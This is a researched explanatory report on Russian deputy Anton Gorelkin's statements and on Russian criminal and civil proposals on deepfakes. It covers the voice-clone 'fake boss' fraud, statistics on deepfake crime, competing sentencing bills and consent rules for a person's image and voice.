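# Anton Gorelkin on deepfakes and criminal or civil liability for their misuse

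## Who Anton Gorelkin is, what counts as a deepfake, and the fraud at issue

Anton Gorelkin is a deputy in the State Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament. He represents part of Kuzbass, a coal region in Siberia, for the governing party, United Russia, and helps run the Duma committee that deals with information technology. Since 2024 he has called for rules on deepfakes, which are video, audio or images made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. The rules under discussion in Russia include criminal penalties for using a deepfake to steal or defame, and civil rules that would give people more control over the use of their face and voice. Other deputies, senators and ministries wrote most of the bills, so a news story quoting Gorelkin on a deepfake bill is not evidence that he drafted it.

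### Gorelkin's post

Committees do much of the detailed work on Russian bills by examining the text, collecting amendments and advising the full chamber how to vote. Gorelkin sits on the Committee on Information Policy, Information Technology and Communications. He was a deputy chairman in September 2024, according to RT's *Russian MPs to tackle deepfakes* (2024), and first deputy chairman by June 2026, according to *Депутат Горелкин* (2026) in the parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета. Russia elected a new Duma that September, and on 13 October *Горелкин переназначен первым зампредом комитета Госдумы по информполитике* (2026), in the business daily Ведомости, reported that the chamber had reappointed him as first deputy chairman.

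Gorelkin describes his record in *Борьба с мошенниками, высокие технологии и полезные дела* (Бердникова, 2026), an interview that the Kuzbass news site Sibdepo published five days before voting began, as an advertisement paid for by his election fund. He counts 77 legislative initiatives of his own over two terms, plus 326 bills that the committee reviewed and revised with his participation. The results he highlights include online services for checking SIM cards and sending appeals to officials, better protection of personal data, and support for Russian software developers, but deepfakes do not come up in the interview.

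The new Duma also reorganized other committees. On 30 September it set up a Committee on Digital Development and Artificial Intelligence under Alexander Sidyakin, whose duties include regulating AI, according to Кашеварова's *В Госдуме IX созыва создали комитет по ИИ и цифровому развитию* (2026). Deputies also split the old committee on state-building and legislation in two, and one of the resulting committees handles criminal and administrative law, according to Парламентская газета's *В Госдуме появится Комитет по цифровому развитию и искусственному интеллекту* (2026). A deepfake bill could now plausibly go to any of several committees. Gorelkin's would be the natural choice for changes to the law on information, but an amendment to the Criminal Code belongs with another committee, and a general definition of a deepfake could easily go to Sidyakin's.

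### How a bill becomes law

Any deputy can introduce a bill, as can senators, the government, the president and regional legislatures. A bill that would cost the federal budget money first needs the government's opinion, and one that amends the Criminal Code needs written opinions from both the government and the Supreme Court. The Duma's steering body, the Duma Council, sends the bill to a lead committee. Deputies then vote on the general idea at first reading, the amendments at second, and the finished text at third. The Federation Council, the upper house, then has 14 days to consider the bill, after which the president has 14 days to sign or veto it. News reports tend to blur these stages. In November 2025, for example, the lead committee on a bill to label AI-made video decided to send it to the Duma Council, according to a note by the law firm KKMP. This moved the bill forward, but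 it was an early step that did not commit the Duma to passing it.

### What counts as a deepfake

The definition above requires both AI and a real person. Take a company director who has never asked her staff for a secret payment. If someone pastes her into a photograph by hand, the picture may be false and damaging, but it is an edited photo because no AI made it. If an actor rings the accounts department and imitates her well, that is human impersonation. If software generates a face and voice for a director who never existed, the result is synthetic but doesn't falsify any real person's words or acts. If AI makes the real director appear to order the payment, the result is a deepfake. Voice cloning, which uses recordings of a person's voice to produce new speech in that voice, is the form of deepfake that needs no picture.

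These distinctions are harder to apply in practice. Ordinary photo editors now have AI features, so whether a retouched picture counts as a deepfake could depend on whether someone used one of them. The accountant who sends the money loses the same amount whether she heard a voice clone or a skilled mimic, so anyone drafting a law has to decide whether that difference should matter.

When the debate began, Russian legislation contained no precise definition of a deepfake, as www1.ru's *Criminal liability may be introduced in Russia for deepfakes* noted in June 2024. Two years later there was still no uniform approach, according to Vladimir Nikishin, who teaches information law at the Kutafin law university in Moscow. His *Регулирование генеративного ИИ в целях противодействия распространению фейковой информации за рубежом* (Никишин, 2026) argues that this makes countermeasures hard to design.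 RT's 2024 article describes deepfakes as AI-generated images, video or audio "typically used to spread disinformation". Written into a statute, that definition would suit a fake campaign video but would be a poor fit for a faked private call to one accountant.

Police have a working classification of their own. Danil Filippov, deputy head of the Interior Ministry's investigative department, set it out at a legal forum in St Petersburg on 24 June 2026, and Бобылева, in *МВД РФ*, reported the names he used:

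- **Animated photo.** Software makes a still picture of someone move, and usually speak.
- **Mask.** One person's face covers another's, so that a performer appears to be somebody else.
- **Avatar.** The software generates both the picture and the voice during a live call.

Filippov considers the avatar the most dangerous because it works in real time. Unlike a recorded clip, an avatar can answer questions. RT's *В МВД назвали дипфейки самой опасной технологией мошенников* (2026) quotes his fear that people will carry out any instruction from a familiar face.

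Engineers classify forgeries differently, though a legislator could not simply adopt their list or the one above. VisionLabs, a Russian maker of deepfake detectors, sorts them into face replacement, face generation, transfer of facial expressions and lip synchronisation, according to Ferra.ru's *В России разработали детектор, определяющий дипфейки* (2026). The mask is roughly face replacement, and an animated photo probably involves transfer of expressions, lip synchronisation or both. But a generated face may belong to nobody, in which case it is not a deepfake in the sense used here. The company's detector also handles only photos and video, so its scheme does not cover a cloned voice on the telephone.

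### The definition Gorelkin promised

On 9 September 2024, Gorelkin said that "today we need to introduce the basic definitions" of what a deepfake is and what kinds there are. RT took the remark from the parliament's newspaper. He said that "the best legal minds" were working on it and that he hoped to present a bill in the autumn session. He also suggested considering a complete ban on AI in election campaigning, and mentioned that the Interior Ministry was drafting amendments to make the use of AI an aggravating factor in crime.

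In February 2024 the newspaper Vedomosti reported that the digital ministry, the Interior Ministry and the media regulator Roskomnadzor had until 1 November to develop rules on deepfakes, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Targets Deepfakes Amid Surge in Phone Scams* (2024). Gorelkin's autumn target fits that deadline closely, and his "legal minds" may have been the ministries' drafters, though he did not say so.

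It is unclear whether Gorelkin ever introduced the bill he had promised. A deepfake bill reached the Duma about a week after his remarks, but it was probably not his, since he had asked for an agreed definition of the word. According to www1.ru's *They Will Fight Back* (2024), the bill would add the use of deepfakes to several articles of the Criminal Code, including those on defamation and fraud. This closely matches a plan for heavier penalties that another deputy, Yaroslav Nilov, then head of the Duma's labour committee, had explained to the newspaper Izvestia in June.

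The later evidence is thin. Gorelkin did not mention a law defining deepfakes in a paid interview two years later, though a candidate fighting phone fraud might be expected to mention one if he had gotten it passed. But the interview covers a decade of work in a few paragraphs, and he probably would not have advertised a bill that was introduced but never passed. This evidence is not enough to credit him with a bill defining deepfakes.

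### How the fraud works

The "fake boss" call, in which criminals pose as the target's employer, made deepfake misuse an urgent subject in early 2024. The Moscow Times describes the scam as a way to get sensitive company information, but criminals can also use it to steal money. A call to the accountant from the earlier example might go as follows.

1. The fraudster finds the names of the director and the accountant, along with a recording of the director, perhaps from a conference talk. Not much is needed. Куницына (2026), in *В России растет количество мошенничеств с использованием цифровых дипфейков*, cites experts who put it at between three and 30 seconds of audio.
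2. An online tool turns the recording into a voice. Russian prosecutors explain this step in a public leaflet, Прокуратура Заднепровского района's *Новый способ мошенничества с использованием Информационно-телекоммуникационных технологий*: the tool is inexpensive, analyses the distinctive features of the voice and reproduces it, accent included.
3. The fraudster arranges for the call to look right, with the director's name and photo on a messenger account or a falsified number on the display.
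4. The accountant answers and hears her director. A supplier must have its money within the hour, the deal is confidential, and she should discuss it with nobody. If the fraudster has a live avatar, she sees the director too.
5. She makes the transfer. The fraudster moves the money on through other accounts, and she learns the truth when she next speaks to the real director.

Fraudsters use the same method to impersonate family members. *When Your Clone Calls* (Šlerka, 2026) describes the case of Sharon Brightwell, an American who received a call in July 2025 that showed her daughter's number. When she answered, she heard her daughter's voice, stammering. She would normally have trusted both the number and the voice, but both were fake, and only the voice involved AI.

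The scheme uses AI in step two and, if there is an avatar, in step four. The research, pressure, secrecy and movement of money are all much older, so some lawyers told Vedomosti in 2024 that the crimes were already punishable and special legislation might be excessive. Voice cloning means people can no longer rely on recognising a voice, a check they make without thinking.

### How much of it there is

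According to official figures given by Filippov, criminals used deepfakes to deceive 4,000 people in the first five months of 2026, and more than 150,000 online services could generate them. Бобылева's report then adds that victims lost 21 billion roubles in total, which seems to refer to those 4,000 people. That would be 5.25 million roubles each, which is possible where people lose their life savings but very high for an average. The sum may instead cover a wider class of fraud. Because the wording is ambiguous, it would be unwise to quote 21 billion as the cost of deepfakes. The figure of 4,000 is firmer, although it presumably leaves out victims who never went to the police or never realised that the voice was synthetic.

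VisionLabs instead counts unique deepfakes, so each forgery counts once however often criminals reuse it. Its chief executive, Dmitry Markov, told Izvestia that 84 had come to light in Russia in 2024, and that the number rose to 627 in 2025 and about 900 by September 2026. Markov says reuse brings the number of attacks into the tens of thousands a year. The company has an interest in these figures because it sells detection technology. CNews' *Технологии VisionLabs помогают распознавать дипфейки при видеозвонках на платформе IVA Technologies* (2026) reports that a Russian video-conferencing firm has built that technology into its platform.

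The series can also be read in two ways. If 900 counts only the first eight months of 2026, deepfakes are appearing about twice as fast as in 2025. If it is a running total, only about 270 were new this year, compared with 543 in 2025, and the pace has slowed. The headline claim of a 10.7-fold increase is 900 divided by 84 under either reading.

Not all of these forgeries are fraud. According to Меркель (2026), in *Поймали в нейросети*, the latest high-profile cases involved the heads of Russian regions, and Куницына's summary of the same Izvestia article also mentions intimate images made without consent, blackmail and extortion. Conversely, a fraudulent one-off call in a cloned voice may leave no file for a detection company to find. A third measure comes from Sberbank, the country's largest bank, whose deputy chairman Stanislav Kuznetsov spoke of a 26-fold rise since the start of 2025,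 in Ведомости's *Количество дипфейков в России выросло в 26 раз с начала 2025 года* (2026). That cannot be the same count as VisionLabs', which less than doubled between the 2025 figure and September 2026. All three sources indicate that the problem is large or growing, but none supports a precise rate.

### Gorelkin on fraud and public awareness

Gorelkin often talks about fraud, but a dated statement from him on cloned voices or faces is hard to find. On 9 June 2026 he used the messaging service Max to comment on "Antifraud 2.0", a second package of anti-fraud measures that the Duma had just passed at second and third reading. He wrote that films and television series neglect fraud. He thought there were some decent documentaries but said makers of fiction were not interested, and he suggested that the state Cinema Fund should pay for such projects as well as for fairy tales. In the September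 interview he called phone fraud one of the most serious challenges for society and said that "laws will not help if a person does not know how to react".

He also said that cybercrime in Kuzbass fell by almost 40% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, partly because of "our work" on the anti-fraud package. The figure comes from a candidate's advertisement and covers all cybercrime in one region. The second package only passed the Duma in June, so any contribution from legislation must have come mostly from earlier laws.

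The package is relevant to cloned voices even though its main provisions, as Парламентская газета summarises them, have nothing to do with AI. Mobile operators must show when a call comes from abroad, which could expose the fake director at step three. Victims can seek compensation if a bank or operator failed to take the required measures to protect them, which matters after step five. Neither provision requires anyone to prove how the fraudster produced the voice, which is a considerable practical advantage over a rule that depends on the word "deepfake".

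Whether awareness helps depends on what people learn. Alexander Kugaevskikh, who runs a master's programme in AI at ITMO University, says in RT's *Учёный Кугаевских* (2026) that a well-made deepfake is now practically impossible to tell from a genuine recording. Teaching the public to listen for a robotic tone would therefore be useless or even harmful, since a good clone would pass the test and seem more credible as a result. The prosecutors' leaflet gives better advice, which is to ask the caller something that only the real person could know, or to agree on a code word with family and friends beforehand. For the accountant, the equivalent is to hang up and ring the director back on a number she already has, which works equally well against a human mimic. A television drama could teach this, so Gorelkin's suggestion is more sensible than it sounds, provided that the characters check who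 is calling instead of spotting the fake by ear.

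## Using a deepfake in a crime as an aggravating factor

According to RT, Gorelkin said in September 2024 that the Interior Ministry was drafting amendments to make the use of AI an aggravating factor, and that a similar measure could be added to electoral law. He gave no wording or penalties and did not argue for the change, although suggesting it for electoral law too implies that he approved. He does not seem to have commented publicly on any of the criminal bills that followed.

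The ministry's work may go back to an instruction from March 2024, when a government commission on crime prevention told several departments to consider making the use of information and communication technologies in a crime an aggravating circumstance and to report by 1 December, according to www1.ru's *Russia to Tighten Criminal Liability for Crimes Using IT Technologies* (2024). That would cover many crimes, since the Interior Ministry registered 677,000 IT crimes in 2023. The version Gorelkin described was limited to the use of AI, but it still went well beyond deepfakes. It would also cover, for example, a fraudster who uses a chatbot to correct the spelling in a scam email.

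Eight days after Gorelkin spoke, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov called criminal liability for audio deepfakes "an absolutely logical step" that Russia should take as soon as possible, according to TASS's *Russia needs law protecting citizens from audio deepfakes as soon as possible*. He said fraudsters had called him too, using familiar voices. But he was commenting on a civil bill about consent to the use of a person's voice, which would not have created any crime. A criminal bill had reached the Duma at about the same time.

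### Two ways to make a sentence heavier

Theft in Russia normally carries up to two years in prison. Breaking into a home to steal is a qualifying feature, which raises the maximum to six years under a higher tier of the article on theft. Taking advantage of a flood to steal is an aggravating circumstance under Article 63 of the Criminal Code, which applies to crimes of every kind. The maximum stays at two years, but the judge has a reason to give a longer sentence within that range.

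Article 63 is a closed list, so judges cannot add to it. They can already consider a cloned voice when they assess how serious a fraud was, but they cannot formally treat it as an aggravating circumstance. The article also bars judges from raising a sentence because of a fact that is already part of the offence, as burglary is in the example above.

An aggravating circumstance can also remove limits on sentencing. Under Article 62, an offender who turns himself in, helps investigators or compensates the victim can receive at most two-thirds of the maximum term, or half with a formal cooperation agreement. Both caps normally apply only if there are no aggravating circumstances. Under Article 56, a court generally cannot imprison a first-time offender for a minor crime, meaning one with a maximum term of three years or less, unless there is an aggravating circumstance. Adding deepfake use to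 Article 63 could therefore allow courts to imprison some first-time offenders whom they otherwise could not.

### The bill of September 2024

Bill No. 718538-8 would add a qualifying feature to six offences: defamation, theft, fraud, computer fraud, extortion and causing property damage by deception. The feature's basic wording covers acts committed using the image or voice of the victim or another person, "including falsified or artificially created" ones, or their biometric data. *Prospects for establishing criminal liability for crimes involving the use of identity substitution technologies* (Alikhadzhiyeva, 2025) attributes the bill to the deputy Yaroslav Nilov and Senator Alexei Pushkov, so it was not the bill Gorelkin had promised.

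The word "including" extends the provision well beyond deepfakes. In the fake boss call, the fraudster puts a genuine photo of the director on a messenger account. On a literal reading, that use of another person's image to commit fraud is enough for the higher penalty, even if he types every message himself.

For fraud, the bill sets a fine of up to 400,000 roubles or up to six years in prison. For defamation, the maximum is two years in prison or a fine of 1.5 million roubles. Defamation on the internet already carries up to two years, so the main change for a typical deepfake smear would be a larger fine. An earlier draft, which www1.ru described in June 2024, set penalties of up to seven years, probably for extortion.

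The government asked for revisions to the bill because the law did not yet regulate "identity substitution" technologies. Pushkov expected slow progress. In TASS's *Russia may adopt bill on punishment for deepfakes use*, he hoped for a first reading by summer 2025 and pointed out that Russia had never had a punishment for falsifying video and voices. The bill had evidently not become law by July 2026, when the Supreme Court was still recommending this kind of change. There is no sign of a first reading by December 2026.

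### The attempts to amend Article 63

Other deputies tried the approach Gorelkin had mentioned. In May 2025 www1.ru reported that the government would not support their bill to add the use of AI to Article 63 because it considered the bill premature.

On 14 July 2026 deputies from the nationalist party LDPR, led by Leonid Slutsky, tried again with bill No. 1288702-8, together with senators Elena Afanasyeva and Vadim Dengin. According to a summary in Парламентская газета, the bill covers video, audio, images and other audiovisual materials made with AI "or other technical means" of processing information. The material must either imitate words or actions of a real person that never happened or show a person whose identity the technology generated. The bill would therefore cover the invented company director, who is not a deepfake as this report uses the term. It might also cover a picture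 altered by hand in an ordinary editing program. Its application to a live call is less clear, because a voice generated as the fraudster speaks may never exist as a recording. The court would have to treat the voice as "other audiovisual materials".

The bill would only affect sentencing for existing crimes and sets no separate penalty. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko replied that the government's position had not changed since its reviews of similar proposals in July 2024 and August 2025. According to Российская газета's *В Думу внесен законопроект, по которому дипфейки при совершении преступлений станут отягчающим обстоятельством* (2026), the Supreme Court had a different objection. It thought that, because so few criminal cases involve AI, a deepfake should be a feature of particular crimes such as fraud, which is roughly what Nilov and Pushkov had proposed. The newspaper thought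 the amendment might take effect in September, but there is no sign that the Duma passed it.

Meanwhile the Investigative Committee, a federal agency that handles serious crimes, was preparing a much broader amendment. Аргументы и факты's *СК предложил считать отягчающим фактором использование ИИ при преступлении* (2026) reported in June that the agency had called for a change to Article 63. The agency had a text by late July. BFM.ru's *VPN и нейросети станут отягчающим обстоятельством при совершении преступлений* (2026) quotes it as covering crimes committed with information and communication technologies, "including artificial intelligence technologies". This wording is close to the commission's formula from March 2024. Read literally, it could cover almost any telephone fraud, with or without AI.

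Anton Tkachev, the deputy who publicly backed the Investigative Committee, is easy to confuse with Gorelkin. They share a first name, and the television channel Звезда's *В Госдуме поддержали идею сделать ИИ отягчающим обстоятельством для преступников* (2026) gives Tkachev the same title as Gorelkin, first deputy chairman of the information policy committee. Tkachev compared AI to a pistol, which is normal at a shooting range but an aggravating factor when someone uses it to kill. The comparison has some legal basis, because Article 63 already lists the use of weapons. It also lists "specially made technical means", though a cloning service that anyone can use online would not easily fit that description.

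On 12 August 2026, Vedomosti reported on another bill, which would increase criminal liability for crimes committed with AI and deepfakes. Nothing links the bill to Gorelkin, and its authors, exact wording, penalties, government review and status in December are unclear. It could be a version of the Investigative Committee's draft, but only the timing suggests this.

### One fraud under three rules

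A fraudster working alone clones a young woman's voice, rings her mother and persuades her to transfer 200,000 roubles, most of the mother's savings. It is his first offence and there are no other aggravating circumstances. This is fraud causing significant damage to a private individual, which carries a maximum of five years in prison under the second part of Article 159.

The table gives the longest prison term a court could impose. It also includes a fraud in which a cloned director's voice costs a company 20 million roubles, a loss large enough for the top tier of Article 159. The last column applies the LDPR bill, on the assumption that its wording covers a live cloned voice. All the figures are for an ordinary trial, because the Code has a separate sentence reduction for some defendants who accept the charge and give up a full hearing of the evidence.

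| Case | Present law | No. 718538-8 | Article 63 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother loses 200,000 roubles; offender does not cooperate | 5 years | 6 years | 5 years |
| Same loss; offender helps investigators | 3 years 4 months | 4 years | 5 years |
| Company loses 20 million roubles; offender does not cooperate | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| Same loss; offender helps investigators | 6 years 8 months | 6 years 8 months | 10 years |

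The Article 63 amendment is milder than the Nilov and Pushkov bill for an offender who does not cooperate, because it leaves the sentencing range unchanged. It is harsher for one who cooperates, because the aggravating factor removes the cap that would limit his sentence to two-thirds of the maximum. Under the bill, the deepfake would be part of the offence instead of an aggravating factor, so he would keep the cap.

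Their bill would also not change the maximum sentence for the largest frauds, where the size of the loss already allows ten years. Its effect is greatest in small cases. A fraudster who takes 200,000 roubles from a company by deceiving its accountant commits basic fraud, because there is no private victim and the loss is not large. The maximum is two years, and a first offender normally cannot go to prison for it. Under No. 718538-8 he could get six years. The Article 63 amendment would keep the two-year maximum but make prison possible.

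These are maximum sentences, and a typical sentence may be well below them. If both changes became law, the rule against double counting would stop a judge from holding the deepfake against a fraud defendant twice. The Article 63 amendment would still apply to crimes other than the six, such as pornography or election interference.

### Whether heavier penalties make sense

Gorelkin gave no argument for the aggravating factor, so the one below is reconstructed from the bills, their supporters and the legal literature. The case for heavier penalties holds only if deepfakes make crimes worse, current law deals with them inadequately, lawmakers can define them, prosecutors can prove their use, and longer sentences would deter offenders.

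#### Do deepfakes make crimes worse?

Ноговицина (2026), in *Депутат Госдумы пояснил, как распознать дипфейк*, reports that the LDPR deputy Valery Seleznev cited figures from Russia's financial intelligence agency that 90% of people cannot tell a fake from the real thing. Deception that nearly everyone fails to detect is plausibly more dangerous than an ordinary lie. Mosechkin (2025), in *Deepfake technologies and biometric data*, adds that faking someone's biometric data shows planning and describes how criminals used a synthesised voice to take $35 million from a bank in the United Arab Emirates.

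The legal scholar Leonid Golovko disagrees. In a passage that Alikhadzhiyeva quotes, he argues that fraud remains fraud whatever the method of deception, and that it is people who make the fake videos, for gain. The size of the loss already determines the tier, so a Russian court could impose a long sentence in the Emirates case without a new rule.

Golovko's argument is a little too broad, because Russian law often does distinguish between methods. Stealing from a bank account, for instance, carries a heavier penalty than ordinary theft. But Mosechkin's history of that rule should worry supporters of the new bills. Legislators justified the rule partly by the technical skill such thefts required. Bank account theft then became the typical form of theft, and the heavier penalty stayed. Voice cloning is already cheap and easy, so a special penalty for it could soon be the normal penalty for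 phone fraud.

#### Is there a gap in present law?

According to The Moscow Times, some lawyers thought in 2024 that existing criminal offences were enough to deal with deepfakes, and recent cases support them. *Голый обман* (Булгаков, 2026) reports that courts in the Bryansk and Lipetsk regions have passed the first sentences for making pornography with a neural network. Prosecutors won these convictions without a deepfake law, although the sentences were suspended, which some people will find too lenient.

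Mosechkin does find some gaps in criminal law. In 2023 people synthesised the voices of Russian dubbing actors and sold the results without the actors' consent, and one well-known actress's voice was used in advertisements for pornography. Defamation is the closest crime, but it requires false information that damages someone's reputation, and an unauthorised advertisement need not contain any.

However, neither kind of bill would close this gap. Aggravating circumstances and qualifying features apply only to acts that are already crimes, so if the unauthorised use of an actor's voice is not a crime, it cannot carry a heavier sentence under either bill. A civil remedy or a separate offence would help. Mosechkin proposes an offence of forging biometric data, but only where the purpose is to commit or conceal another crime, which would leave out many of the actors' cases. Under a wider offence,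 someone who makes deepfake pornography could face two charges for the same act, a problem that the scholar V. N. Sitnik raises in Alikhadzhiyeva's survey.

These bills therefore address a gap in how severely the law punishes the misuse of deepfakes. That concern is legitimate, but it supports a much weaker claim than that the law cannot hold people liable for such misuse.

#### Can the law define a deepfake?

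The government's main objection is that the Criminal Code should not use a concept that the rest of the law leaves undefined. In its review of the LDPR bill, it warned of "substantial risks" that courts would apply the law incorrectly. This makes Gorelkin's first demand more important than his remark about sentencing. The basic definition he promised for autumn 2024 would have removed much of the objection, but the government was still raising it nearly two years later.

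One reply to this objection is that the Code can define its own terms. Many of its articles have explanatory notes, and Alikhadzhiyeva suggests one for bill No. 718538-8. The objection has less force against the LDPR bill, which describes the material it covers in some detail.

The harder problem is deciding what the aggravating factor should cover. Alikhadzhiyeva points out that No. 718538-8 describes the same feature differently in different articles. For example, the extortion clause refers to the victim or people close to them, while the fraud clause refers to the victim or anyone else, even though fraudsters are especially likely to imitate relatives. She also objects that six offences are too few and lists dozens of others that a deepfake could facilitate, from incitement to suicide to market manipulation and forged evidence. She would use Article 63 instead, but her wording covers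 any crime committed with personal data, real or fake. A victim's name and telephone number are personal data, so it would apply to almost all phone fraud.

Mosechkin considers the focus on AI a mistake because a realistic silicone mask or a photo forged by hand can deceive people just as well, and a rule about AI would cover neither. He also thinks separate tiers can distinguish degrees of seriousness better than Article 63 can. The Supreme Court agrees with him on this point, but Alikhadzhiyeva does not.

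#### Can prosecutors prove it?

Under any of these rules, the prosecution would have to prove the fraud and also show that the voice came from software rather than a good mimic. That could be hard after a telephone call, which may leave no recording to examine.

Stepanov and Basangov (2026) write in *Technology of Deepfake* that Russian forensic experts have no approved methods for detecting deepfakes. Older methods look for signs of human editing, and generators keep removing the flaws that used to reveal fakes. Because detection is uncertain, defendants can also dismiss a genuine recording as a deepfake, a tactic known as the liar's dividend. Stepanov and Basangov want courts to require a documented history for digital evidence, including file data, cryptographic fingerprints and a record of who stored it. Without that history, a court would presume that AI had generated the material.

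This presumption may be sensible for keeping doubtful recordings out of a trial, but it would be dangerous for proving an aggravating circumstance. If the prosecution has a recording of a fraudulent call but no reliable history of that recording, the court would presume the fact that increases the sentence, and the defendant would have to disprove it.

Prosecutors might find other evidence, such as the cloning program on a seized computer, payments to an online service or messages between accomplices. SecurityLab's *Голос вашей мамы в трубке может быть дипфейком* (2026) covers a Justice Ministry proposal to punish deception by deepfake more heavily than ordinary deception. It describes one person making the fake and passing it to an organiser, who calls the victim. That handover can leave traces even if the call does not.

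The best evidence will often be a confession, which the Article 63 amendment could discourage. A fraudster who explains how he cloned the voice would prove the aggravating circumstance and so lose the reduction that Article 62 offers for helping investigators. In the mother's case, this could raise his maximum sentence from three years and four months to five years. A competent lawyer would tell him to admit the call and keep quiet about the software. No. 718538-8 has less of this problem, although its higher maximum also gives him a reason to stay silent.

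#### Would longer sentences deter anyone?

Treating the use of a deepfake as an aggravating factor would probably deter few people, at least in phone fraud. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. A caller working from another country may reasonably expect never to face a Russian court, so a longer sentence is unlikely to change his mind. It might matter more to people inside Russia who move the money or make fakes to order, since police can reach them.

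The better argument for a higher maximum is that it would give police more time to pursue a case and let them act earlier. With a six-year maximum, fraud by cloned voice would become a "grave" crime in Russian law. The time limit for prosecution would rise from six years to ten in the mother's case, and from two to ten in the small company fraud. Russian law punishes preparation only for grave and especially grave crimes, so the change would also let police act against someone who had cloned the director's voice for a fraud but had not yet called the accountant. An amendment to Article 63 would do neither, because it would not change the maximum sentence, which determines the category of the crime.

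## Civil protection of a person's voice and likeness

Gorelkin has said little in public about civil rights over a person's voice or face. No dated statement by him on the voice bill of September 2024, biometric data or performers' voices is easy to find, though there may be an older one. His closest comment came on 19 October 2026, when, according to RT, he called for a guaranteed right to have a human specialist review decisions made with AI. That might help someone whose loan application was rejected by an algorithm, but it doesn't address copying a person's voice or face. In his September interview he counted better protection of personal data among his results, and a voice can be personal data, but he did not make that connection. His party and committee post don't show what he thinks on this issue, and the proposals below are other people's.

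### What a civil claim can do

The state brings a prosecution, which mainly results in punishment, whereas in a civil claim the victim chooses whom to sue and what to ask the court for. Suppose a furniture shop advertises its desks with a deepfake of the company director from the earlier examples. She has lost no money and mainly wants the advertisement removed. She can ask a court to order its deletion, ban its further use and award her compensation, without showing that the shop committed a crime.

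The drawback is that she has to identify the shop, collect evidence and usually pay a lawyer before she recovers anything. But she has more time than a prosecutor would, because Russian law generally sets no time limit on claims to protect personal non-property rights. These are rights that attach to a person and are not property, such as the right to a name or an image.

### The rule on images

Article 152.1 of the Civil Code generally allows others to publish or use a person's image only with consent. After the person's death, consent must come from the children and surviving spouse, or from the parents if there are neither. The article gives photographs, video and works of art as examples and does not mention AI, but it probably covers deepfakes anyway. A painted portrait is an image of the sitter even if the painter invented the background and clothes, and by the same logic a fake video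 in which viewers recognise a real person should count as that person's image. According to RT, the lawyer Boris Gerasin said in September 2026 that Russia has no direct ban on deepfakes but that the Civil Code limits their use.

Consent is not required in three cases: when the image is used in the public interest, when it comes from footage of a public place or event and the person is not the main subject, and when the person posed for it for payment. A wide shot of a conference hall with the director in the third row therefore needs no consent, but a close-up of her in the shop's advertisement does. The last two exceptions are hard to apply to deepfakes because they concern the way a camera captured a real scene. If the shop made a deepfake video from a brochure photo she was paid to pose for, a court would probably distinguish the photo from the video, for which she never posed.

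Proof is easier than in a criminal case. Under Supreme Court guidance from 2015, the claimant must prove that the defendant published her image, and the defendant must then prove that publication was lawful. It makes no difference whether the image was made with software or by hand. For faces, Article 152.1 therefore avoids both the missing definition and the forensic problem that affect the criminal bills.

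If the director wins, the court can order the shop to delete the images online and can have physical copies destroyed. She can also claim compensation for moral harm, the Russian legal term for physical or mental suffering. The law sets no fixed amount, so the judge considers how much she suffered, how far the shop was at fault and what is reasonable and fair. Awards are often small compared with an advertising budget, so the order to stop may matter more to her than the money.

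### The gap for voice

Now suppose the shop makes a radio advertisement in the director's cloned voice. Article 152.1 does not apply because there is no image, and the Code has no equivalent article for voices. In *Уголовно-правовые и цивилистические аспекты охраны голоса*, Khokhlova (2025) compares criminal and civil ways of protecting a voice and notes that the law does not regulate synthesised voices.

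The director could still argue that the rule on images should extend to voices by analogy, because the Code's list of protected personal interests is open-ended. She could also sue over damage to her reputation if the advertisement caused any. But she would first have to persuade the court that a right to her voice exists, which would be expensive for a dispute over a radio advertisement. A video that copies both her face and her voice is easier to challenge, since she can rely on the rule on images. The gap therefore matters most when only the voice is copied, which particularly affects voice actors because they sell audio alone.

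Parliament has already closed the gap for election campaigns, but not for businesses such as the furniture shop. Business Magazine's *Russian Parliament Restricts Use of AI Avatars in Election Campaigns* (2026) reports that campaigners now need written consent to use a citizen's AI-made image or voice.

### The voice bill of September 2024

A civil bill to protect a person's voice reached the Duma in mid-September 2024. According to www1.ru's *Protecting a person's voice from AI proposed in Russia* (2024), the bill would protect the voice as an object of personal non-property rights, by analogy with a person's image. Senator Artem Sheikin argued for it on the grounds that current law protects a voice only where it forms part of an item of intellectual property, such as a recorded performance. Nothing links Gorelkin to the drafting. Peskov was discussing this bill when he called for criminal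 liability for audio deepfakes.

The central clause requires a person's consent to use a recording that contains their voice, including one generated with AI. This would give the director a claim over the radio advertisement that she does not have now. She would not have to show that anyone believed the advertisement or that it harmed her reputation.

According to www1.ru, the bill would not require consent if the use served state or public interests, or if the speaker was paid to make the recording. The payment exception makes some sense for images, since a model paid for a photo shoot expects the photos to be published. For voices, it could defeat much of the bill's purpose. Voice actors are paid for nearly all their recordings, so a company could argue that it needs no permission to clone their voices, even though their complaints had made the issue prominent. A court could apply the exception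 only to the recording the actor was paid to make, and not to new speech generated from it, but it would be safer to write that limit into the bill.

Recordings published in breach of the rules would be withdrawn from circulation. This remedy works better for a batch of audiobooks than for a voice clone, because if the shop deletes its advertisement but keeps the software that produced it, it can make another within minutes. The director would therefore also need an order against further use, but that order would bind only the shop and not a stranger with a copy of the same voice model.

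Under the bill, the closest relatives decide whether a voice may be used after the speaker's death, as with images. This matters for dubbing, where a studio might want to keep a dead actor's voice in a long-running series. The bill does not settle what happens if the actor refused while alive but the children later agree.

There is no sign that the bill had passed even a first reading by December 2026. In a June 2026 column for Парламентская газета, Sheikin was still calling for liability for unlawfully creating digital copies of a person, and he did not mention the bill.

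### Three ways to protect a voice

The bill uses the first of three possible models, the personal non-property right. Everyone has this right, whether or not their voice has market value. People cannot sell it outright and can only consent to particular uses. This breadth is useful because the problem concerns ordinary people as well as artists, as Budnik and Evpak (2024) recognise in *Human Voice*.

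The second model treats the voice as intellectual property that its owner can license. An actor could then allow a company to use a synthetic copy for two years, in one language and for one product. The actor could charge for the license, and the company would know which uses it had paid for. Russian law already gives performers rights over their performances, but these cover what the actor recorded and do not clearly cover a new sentence in the same voice. A full property right would close that gap, but a young actor could sign away every future use of her voice in her first contract.

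Under the third model, a voice is biometric personal data. Russian law has strict consent rules for biometrics, but they cover only bodily features that an organisation uses to establish who someone is. A bank does this when it checks a caller's voice against a stored sample. A studio that clones a voice for an audiobook already knows whose voice it is, so the strict rules may not apply. Olifirenko (2025) discusses a related problem, the use of faces and voices as training material. The main advantage of data protection law is that a regulator can act without waiting for the victim to sue.

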